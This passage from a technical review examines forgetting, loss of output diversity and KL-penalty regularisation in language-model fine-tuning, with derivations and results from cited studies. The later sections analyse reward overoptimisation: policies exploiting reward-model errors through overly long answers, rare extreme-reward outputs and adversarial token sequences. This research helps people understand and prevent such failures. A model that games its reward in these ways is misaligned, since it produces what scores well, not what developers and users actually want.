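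In the language models, the fit between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. The researchers attributed this to noisy estimates of both quantities. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a similar relationship when the old behaviour came from preference training. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, models that had moved further in KL divergence scored lower on safety and helpfulness rewards, and larger models lost less. But *RL's Razor* found the same trade-off under SFT at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so size doesn't reliably protect a model.

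The relationship has a gap in it, because the KL divergence comes from the new task's prompts and the forgetting happens on others. If the two policies' answers to the old prompts were known to be close, a bound on forgetting would follow from a standard result, Pinsker's inequality. For accuracy, which lies between 0 and 1,

$$\big|\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{old\ prompts}}}$$

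A divergence of 0.02 on translation prompts would therefore limit the loss of translation accuracy to 10 percentage points. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this general kind for sequences of tasks, and points out that limiting divergence on the new prompts protects the old task only if the two sets of prompts are similar enough. It is still unclear why the new prompts predicted forgetting so well on unrelated benchmarks. In the toy network, updates that caused a larger KL change on parity also pointed more in the direction that raises loss on clothing. This connects the finding to the gradient derivation, but the researchers say they cannot explain the mechanism.

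### Why on-policy training stays closer

*RL's Razor* attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data. The argument is easiest to follow when an answer is simply correct or incorrect. Suppose the current policy $p$ gives a total probability of $p(S)$ to the set $S$ of correct answers, and let $q$ be any policy that gives only correct answers. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S)$$

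where $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the current policy with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up to add to one. Only the first term depends on $q$, and it is zero when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$. So when a model samples its own answers and keeps the correct ones, those answers follow the perfect policy that is closest to where the model already is.

In ParityMNIST, a base network shown a picture of a 4 might give each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. Removing the odd labels raises each even label to 0.2, which is a KL divergence of $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.11, from the base network. SFT labels that are always "0" are equally correct, but matching them gives a divergence of $-\log 0.18$, or about 1.71.

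Each policy-gradient step moves the model towards the filtered distribution, and the next step starts from the updated model. The researchers prove that this process converges on the perfect policy closest to the starting model, among the policies the model can represent. The proof assumes a reward of 0 or 1, a finite set of answers and a family of policies with a convenient geometry. The researchers acknowledge that neural networks generally lack that geometry, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that a real training run will follow it.

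One experiment tested this idea by giving SFT better labels. For each image, the labels came from the fully correct distribution closest to the base network's own. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the distribution the network ends up with than on the training algorithm, and that reinforcement learning tends to reach a distribution close to the base network's without being explicitly constrained to.

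Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it lowers the probability of bad answers. To separate this from the effect of on-policy data, the researchers ran four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and the simpler 1–0 Reinforce are both on-policy, but Reinforce learns only from correct answers, while GRPO also uses wrong ones. SFT and SimPO are off-policy. SFT uses only correct answers, while SimPO, a preference loss similar to DPO but without a reference model, compared correct answers with wrong ones from an outside model. The two on-policy methods behaved alike, as did the two off-policy ones, whether or not they used wrong answers.

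The SimPO result is the most directly relevant to preference training because it suggests that learning from other models' preference pairs can cause as much forgetting as imitating their answers. However, it comes from one task and one small model. Standard DPO also draws its pairs from the reference model, which keeps them closer to the policy than the outside answers in this test.

### Competing explanations

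Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, agree that on-policy data is the cause but give a different reason. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested them on the other tasks, including safety. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points with SFT and lost an average of 36.4 on the other tasks. With GRPO it gained 60.4 points and lost nothing. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6% to zero after SFT on Countdown but was 42.0% after GRPO. It seems more likely that the model stopped holding conversations than that it lost its knowledge, so part of this forgetting may be a change in the form of its answers.

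Their explanation starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning should be quicker than SFT to abandon old abilities. SFT minimises the KL divergence from the target to the policy, which penalises the policy for missing any answer the target contains. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, which penalises answers the target lacks but lets the policy omit some that the target contains.

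In a simulation where the policy is a single bell curve, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT. When overlap with the new target rose by 0.9, the SFT objective lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and the reinforcement learning objective lost 0.70. The result reversed when the policy had two peaks, one for old abilities and one near the new task. Reinforcement learning, which trains on the model's own samples, moved the second peak to the target and left the first largely unchanged. SFT, which trains on the target's samples, moved probability out of the old peak to cover them and reduced the old overlap by 0.12. A language model has many kinds of behaviour, so the two-peak case is probably the better analogy. Even in that case, on-policy training began to forget when the new target was further away.

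Chen and colleagues found that KL divergence from the initial model predicted forgetting less well than *RL's Razor* suggests, with a correlation of 0.52. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced a divergence of 48.4 and 28.9 points of forgetting, while SFT on the model's own initial answers produced a smaller divergence (39.3) but more forgetting (34.6 points). Part of the disagreement between the papers may come from pooling tasks, because divergences on Countdown were often more than ten times as large as on the other tasks without a matching increase in forgetting.

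The same experiment raises a problem for the theory behind *RL's Razor*. Correct answers from the initial model follow the closest perfect policy exactly, so SFT on them should cause very little forgetting, but it caused a lot. The measured divergence suggests that SFT overshot this policy. On general knowledge, GRPO moved the Llama model by only 4.1, while SFT moved it nearly ten times as far, presumably because it trained repeatedly on a small fixed sample. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT on the new task with little or no forgetting.

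Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, give a third explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles images and text, on seven question-answering datasets in turn. On average, accuracy ended 10.4 points below its best after SFT and 2.3 points below after GRPO. SFT also lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly.

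GRPO may forget less than SFT because it often makes no update at all. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, or all eight are right, none beats the group's average, so the model has nothing to learn from. SFT pushes the model towards the reference answer every time, even when the question is far too hard for it. The researchers who propose this explanation present it as an interpretation of their experiments and say they haven't proved it.

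One of their own results counts against it. Removing the questions the model couldn't answer should have reduced forgetting, but average forgetting rose from 2.3 points to 4.5. Chen and colleagues also found low forgetting with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. That result is less decisive because REINFORCE learned much less on Countdown, gaining 7.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B where GRPO gained 60.4, and a model that has barely changed has little opportunity to forget. With rewards of 0 and 1, REINFORCE also makes no update when every answer is wrong.

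Neither group thinks the KL penalty explains the difference. Chen and colleagues removed it and found a similar trade-off in every case except Llama models trained on instruction following. Lai and colleagues found almost the same average accuracy across their seven datasets without it, but training became unstable and they had to restart from earlier checkpoints. When it reasoned before answering, the model without the penalty also fell from 86.6% to 74.2% on a test of whether models report objects that aren't in the image, so the penalty evidently gave some protection.

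### The learning rate as a rival cause

All of these comparisons change several things at once when they switch from SFT to reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, which alone could account for much of their gap. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tried to isolate the effect of the source of the answers. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next token. This let them switch between answers written by the student and by the teacher while keeping everything else the same.

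On-policy answers did not consistently reduce forgetting. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, but at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ they dropped by 11.2 to 14.0 points, regardless of who wrote the answers. In a finer sweep on Countdown, training on the teacher's answers caused slightly less forgetting in nearly every comparison. With the version of the loss that averages over the teacher's probabilities, the lower rate also barely reduced accuracy on the new task.

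This is good evidence that on-policy data isn't enough to prevent forgetting, and that some published losses of ability come from an unnecessarily high learning rate. It doesn't overturn the earlier results. *RL's Razor* searched overlapping ranges of learning rates for both methods and still found a gap between them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting under SFT, but the model then failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

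The two sets of results may be compatible, because distillation on the student's own answers still pulls the student towards the teacher, with no step that filters those answers and leaves the rest of the student's behaviour alone. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes this argument for self-distillation, where the teacher is a copy of the model with extra information in its prompt. It proves that the teacher's target is further from the starting model than the same success rate requires, and predicts more forgetting as a result. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) nevertheless reports a better trade-off for this method than for GRPO on coding problems. It also found more forgetting from SFT on the same teacher's successful answers, so on-policy data seemed to help there.

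### From correct answers to preferred ones

Most of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. With a reward of 0 or 1, the pressure to change disappears once every answer is correct. Preference training uses a learned reward model that gives almost every answer a different score, so there is nearly always a slightly better one to move towards. Suppose two fully on-policy runs start from a policy that spreads its probability evenly over a million answers. If half the answers are correct and the first run is rewarded only for correctness, the closest policy that is always correct is at a KL divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69, from the starting policy. If the second run pursues the single highest score among the million, the divergence reaches $\log 1{,}000{,}000$, about 13.8.

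This may be why the OpenLLaMA model that Lin and colleagues trained kept getting worse at reading and translation. It learned from its own answers, but every round moved it towards the one that a reward model scored highest out of 32. On-policy data reduces forgetting for a given improvement on a checkable task, but that result is much weaker evidence about what happens when the reward has no natural stopping point.

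The reinforcement learning runs in these studies also used models with at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and *RL's Razor* leaves open whether its relationship holds at the scale of leading systems. A more direct test for preference training, which none of these studies ran, would train two copies of one SFT model on the same prompts, one against a correctness check and the other against a learned reward model, and compare forgetting at equal KL divergence.

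## What the KL penalty limits and what it leaves open

Forgetting tends to rise with KL divergence from the starting model, so a penalty on that divergence is an obvious defence, and most preference training already includes one. The penalty limits how far the model moves during reward maximisation, but it has much less control over which behaviour the model loses. The penalty is also the same whether or not a higher reward reflects better answers.

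### The policy the penalty aims for

For a given prompt, the objective is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Both parts are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Now take the distribution that multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the results add up to one:

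$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put that into the objective and the reference model cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

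The policy affects only the second term. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$, the exact solution that DPO relies on.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The better one has a reward of 1 and starts with a probability of 0.2, and the other has a reward of 0.

| β | Probability of the better answer | KL divergence (nats) |
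|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1.61 |

The divergence here can't exceed $\log 5$, about 1.61, which is its value when the policy always gives the better answer. At $\beta = 0.1$ it nearly reaches that limit. The other answer used to appear four times in five and now appears about once in 5,500.

A small $\beta$ turns mild preferences into near-certainties, because training multiplies the odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the gap in reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds by nearly 150, although people split only about 62 to 38 on such a pair under the Bradley-Terry model. At a gap of 1, the policy almost stops giving the lower-scoring answer, even though 27% of people prefer it. This is an improvement if the lower-scoring answer is wrong, but otherwise the policy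 loses an answer that many people prefer.

### How answers lose their variety

The best policy keeps equally rewarded answers in the same proportions as the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. If the reference model solves a problem with algebra nine times for every time it uses a diagram, and a program marks both solutions correct, the best policy keeps that nine-to-one ratio. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) concludes that when the penalty is weak or rewards are equal, the policy that maximises the objective tends to be concentrated on a narrow range of answers. A model could therefore lose variety even if its training worked perfectly.

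*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but is more optimistic, arguing that the penalty prevents collapse because every answer the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability. That probability does stay above zero, but it can be too small to matter in practice. If an answer has a probability of 0.0002, a user who asks the question ten times will almost certainly not see it.

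A policy can also stop giving whole kinds of answer and incur only a small penalty. Suppose it keeps a set of answers that had total probability $p$ in the reference model, preserves their relative proportions and never gives any other answer. The KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is then $\log(1/p)$. Dropping a style that made up 5% of the reference model's answers gives a divergence of about 0.05 nats, and dropping half of all answers gives 0.69. These values are small because the divergence is an average over the answers the policy still gives, so dropped answers add nothing to it. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, would be infinite in both cases.

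*ARMOR* (2026), which proposes using samples from outside the current policy to stabilise reinforcement learning, tracked both directions of the KL divergence during training. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence in the penalised direction, but the divergence in the opposite direction fell much more slowly, which suggests that the model was still dropping kinds of answer it used to give. Penalising the opposite direction may have its own drawback. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) tried penalising each direction on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and got better results from the usual one, probably because the opposite direction kept the answers more varied than is useful for mathematics.

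A real model may also be unable to represent $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ then favours narrow policies. Suppose a model can reach only two policies, a varied one that is correct 98% of the time at a divergence of 0.7 and a repetitive one that is correct 99.5% of the time at a divergence of 5. At $\beta = 0.01$ the varied policy has the better objective, 0.973 against 0.945. At $\beta = 0.001$ the repetitive policy has the better objective, 0.990 against 0.979, because its 1.5-point advantage in accuracy outweighs the penalty for its larger divergence.

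*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies that found less varied output after preference training despite the KL term, but the best recent evidence on where the loss happens points mostly to a stage before reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter versions on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

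| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (no SFT or DPO) | n/a | n/a | −7 | 93% |

SFT has no reward and no $\beta$, yet it accounts for the largest loss of variety in both full recipes. The Think version probably narrowed so much because it learned from the reasoning of just two other models. If the reference model is an SFT model that has already lost 62% of its variety, a KL penalty will help keep the trained model narrow.

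Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, and losing that was an improvement. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, only 38% of the decline remained when Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone. On IFEval, which tests precise instructions, 83% remained. In creative writing, diversity fell by about 63% in both full recipes, although a judge model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The training therefore made it easier to get one good story but harder to get ten different ones. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the same kind of narrowing explains why aligned models are worse at predicting players in repeated games, but they didn't test whether a stronger KL penalty would prevent it.

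### When the proxy rises and quality falls

A penalty might still be worth using despite its drawbacks if it kept the model from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Testing this with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a "gold" reward model, a six-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both reward models. The proxy score is what a developer would see during training, and the gold score stands in for the quality the developer wants.

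They optimised in two ways. The first was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The second was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. Its KL divergence from the original model follows from $n$ alone as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

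$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ determines how quickly the score rises, and $b$ determines how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. The score peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-$n$, $a - 2bd = 0$, so $d = a/2b$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b \log d - b = 0$, so $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The coefficients below are invented.

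| | Best-of-$n$, $a=1$, $b=0.2$ | Reinforcement learning, $a=0.6$, $b=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $d$ at the peak | 2.5 | 7.4 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 54.6 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| Gold score at twice that $d$ | 0 | 0.91 |

Best-of-$n$ reaches its peak when choosing from about 1,400 answers. With these numbers, a divergence of 10 nats is past the peak for best-of-$n$ but well short of it for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the gold score and to damage it, and they warn against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation across methods.

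Better reward models lower $b$. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ hardly depended on the size of the reward model, so almost all the benefit of a larger one came from a lower $b$. The formula is very sensitive to $b$. In the example, reducing it from 0.2 to 0.15 doubles the peak gold score to about 3.0. I would not rely on the exact figure, since the curve is an empirical fit and can't be right near the origin, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ curve has somewhat stronger support, because the researchers chose it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to 60,000.

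Random noise in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then selecting answers with a higher proxy score still raises the gold score on average, but by less than the proxy score. With equal variances, the gold score rises half as much. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the reward model trained on. For example, longer answers may have been reliably better in the training data, and the policy then produces answers so long that this no longer holds.

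The researchers varied the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, with a policy and reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. For a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score. Changing $\beta$ therefore moved the policy along the same curve of gold score against KL divergence, much as stopping early would. The researchers caution that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and PPO already restrains each update, which may leave less for an explicit penalty to do. The experiment didn't include general benchmarks, so it doesn't show how much the penalty protects abilities such as French or reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues did include KL penalties among the remedies for the alignment tax that they compared with weight averaging.

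Even if the penalty only selects a stopping point, a developer needs to know where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate the answer to the number of comparisons $M$ behind the reward model. They assume that the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each answer in the data is relevant to a new prompt with probability $p$. No policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can then gain more than

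$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

A KL divergence of $K$ nats is roughly like picking the best of $e^K$ answers, but $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, so they can't identify the best of a larger number. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises the useful KL divergence from 8.7 to 13.3 nats and the maximum reward gain by less than a quarter, from about 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations.

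In their experiments, the best achievable gold score also grew very slowly with more comparisons. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and the score grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the data couldn't distinguish this from growth with $\log M$. More importantly, Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and trained no policies. Reinforcement learning uses KL divergence much less efficiently than best-of-$n$, so a developer shouldn't take 13 nats as a setting for PPO.

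### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether over-optimisation also occurs with DPO, which has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 judged the results against summaries from the dataset.

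The win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. With a small $\beta$, most models did best after only a quarter of the data and then got worse. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results when the win rate replaced the gold score, though a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well. The one-billion-parameter models overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

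IPO's advantage probably comes from the shape of its loss. Let $z$ be the gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. DPO minimises $-\log \sigma(z)$, which keeps falling as $z$ grows, so training still favours a wider gap on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. IPO minimises $(z - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $z = 1$, so training favours narrowing any gap wider than that. In DPO, $\beta$ affects how fast the policy moves away from the reference model, but no finite gap minimises the loss.

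Correcting for length, the most familiar exploit, changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but the models still overoptimised, and at low divergence they did worse than with ordinary training. Rafailov and colleagues also found that for DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly was a good guide to the quality of its summaries. This makes DPO harder to monitor in practice, because a training run produces those numbers automatically, while finding the point where quality peaks requires new judgements of the model's own answers at several checkpoints.

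### Rare answers with enormous rewards

The curves so far describe a gradual decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a case where a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the model it started from, yet be no better than that model. This requires the error in the reward to be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

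A policy can behave exactly like the reference model most of the time and occasionally give an answer with an extremely high reward. If it gives answers with a reward above some threshold $t$ with probability $10/t$, those answers alone contribute at least 10 to the average reward, however large $t$ is. The resulting KL divergence depends on how rarely the reference model gives such answers.

| Probability of a reward above $t$ in the reference model | $t$ | Probability in the new policy | KL divergence |
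|---|---|---|---|
| $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 |
| $1/t^2$ (heavy tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000 | 1% | 9.9 |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same increase in reward with an arbitrarily small penalty by choosing rarer and more extreme answers. If those rewards are errors, the quality of the other 99.999% of its answers is unchanged. With the light tail, the increase always requires about 10 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, then lowering $\beta$ raises true quality without limit.

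They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one called Starling with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. It was unclear whether its scores for random strings of tokens were light-tailed too. They then searched for the token sequences that Starling would score highest. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in average reward from this exploit, despite a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the Llama model.

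Tests on two fairly small reward models suggest that real ones don't fit the catastrophic case. The tests measured total reward rather than the error in it, but a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in the total. Developers can also rule out the problem by capping the reward. However, the reassuring theorem probably doesn't apply, because it assumes that errors are independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems false in practice. The results from Gao and colleagues also suggest that it doesn't apply, since their gold score fell at high divergence even with ordinary reward models. Light tails therefore prevent one extreme failure but not the usual kind of overoptimisation.

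### Moving the reference model

If the trouble with the penalty is that it ties the policy to its starting point, one answer is to let that point move. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that PPO restricts the policy twice, because clipping keeps it near its recent version while the penalty keeps it near the original. As training goes on, the two regions overlap less and less. Their method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), replaces both restrictions with a weighted pair of KL penalties, giving weight $\alpha$ to divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ and weight $1 - \alpha$ to divergence from the current one $\pi_t$. The best next policy is then

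$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\; \pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; e^{A(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $A(x,y)$, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus the average for that prompt. In practice, DAR samples answers from the current model, gives each a weight according to this formula and fine-tunes on them in the ordinary supervised way.

Let $u_t$ be the logarithm of $\pi_t/\pi_0$ for one answer after round $t$. Apart from a constant that depends on the prompt, each round gives $u_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,u_t + r/\beta$, which settles at $u = r/(\alpha\beta)$. The resulting policy is the best policy for the ordinary fixed penalty with coefficient $\alpha\beta$. In the two-answer example with $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the better answer's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.40, 0.53 and 0.59, and settles at 0.65, the same value as under the fixed penalty with coefficient 0.5.

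With exact updates and unchanging rewards, then, the moving reference model leads to the same frontier as a fixed one. Any advantage must come from getting closer to that frontier in a real training run, which is possible because PPO and GRPO are known to fall short of the best possible trade-off. The calculation ignores how DAR rescales advantages and clips large weights, but it explains what happened when He and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero. Nothing then held the policy near the original model, and it began to exploit the reward with needlessly long answers, 8% of which never reached the end-of-answer marker.

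Models trained with DAR from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model had a reported average win rate of 92.4% against the original model across three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. Much of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summarisation, where DAR reached 98.3% and GRPO 83.0%. On harmlessness, the two were nearly level at 85.8% and 85.5%.

The evidence that DAR gives a better frontier between reward and KL divergence is weaker. He et al. swept $\beta$ for each method and DAR performed best, but the horizontal axis for DAR shows a weighted sum of the policy's divergences from the original model and from its own recent version. This sum can be much smaller than the divergence from the original model. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a policy 20 nats from the original and 1 nat from its recent version would appear at 2.9. A fair comparison would plot every method against its divergence from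 the original model, since that divergence is the one linked to forgetting.

The main results for DAR are rewards, win rates and scores on two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades answers out of ten, a Qwen2 model's score rose from 8.33 to 8.54 with DAR and to 8.43 with GRPO. A broad collapse in general ability is unlikely given these scores. But the scores depend on the kind of answer that preference training aims for, so they would barely change if the model became modestly worse at translation or reading comprehension.

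### Training without a penalty

Some developers have dropped the KL term. Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning stage had none and used rewards that a program could verify. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that when $\beta = 0$, nothing in the objective protects diversity, and *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without the penalty, diversity kept falling throughout training. Adding a penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy, and whether this was worthwhile depended on how capable the base model was.

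But the effect of training without a KL penalty appears to depend heavily on the starting model. In Olmo 3, the reinforcement learning stage had no penalty, yet it slightly increased the Think model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this model had already lost so much diversity that it had room to explore. The Instruct model had more diversity left when it was trained with the same method, and it became narrower. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, that stage alone removed 37% of the base model's diversity, because the reward concentrated the model on the dominant correct method.

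Karouzos and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics, code and instruction following, and used a judge model to assess summaries and stories. But they compared released checkpoints and had no matching run with a KL penalty, so we can't tell from their results whether leaving the penalty out improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence, or how much it reduced abilities outside the training.

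The case for omitting the penalty is much stronger when a program checks the answers, because a correct solution to an equation stays correct however far the policy has moved. A learned reward model becomes less reliable as the answers differ more from those it was trained on. Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, and in those runs the gold score eventually fell. Success without a penalty in mathematics is therefore little reason to remove it from training on human preferences.

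## Mixing in old data and choosing preference pairs

A KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model only on the training prompts, so it can easily miss a loss of French when those prompts are in English. Changing the training data is a more direct defence. Developers can mix in old data, which is called replay, or drop the preference pairs that seem most likely to do damage. Replay clearly works, at least for some abilities. The case for choosing pairs is newer and depends a good deal on how researchers measure the results.

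### Pre-training text in the PPO updates

The standard InstructGPT models used a variant of PPO called PPO-ptx, which adds one term to the usual objective:

$$J(\pi) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average reward minus the KL penalty, $z$ is a passage of pre-training text and $\gamma$ sets the weight on it. The new term is the ordinary next-token objective from pre-training. Maximising it is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{pre}}\,\|\,\pi)$, because the term equals the negative of this KL plus a constant. The term therefore penalises the policy for giving low probability to any kind of text in the sample, whereas the usual KL penalty barely increases when the policy stops giving a kind of answer.

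For each small batch, Ouyang and colleagues computed a PPO gradient and a pre-training gradient, multiplied the pre-training gradient by $\gamma = 27.8$ and added the two. They used eight pre-training passages for every answer the policy generated, or about two million passages in total. The table gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
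| HellaSwag, no examples in the prompt | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| French to English, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| SQuAD, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuAD, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |

PPO-ptx more than reversed the loss on HellaSwag and recovered about two-thirds of the loss in translation. It recovered very little on DROP when the prompt had no examples. But the SFT model did about as badly on that test, and the SFT model matched GPT-3 when the prompt included examples, so most of the loss probably arose before preference training, from the form of the answers. HellaSwag and translation are also fairer tests because Ouyang and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ on SQuAD and DROP.

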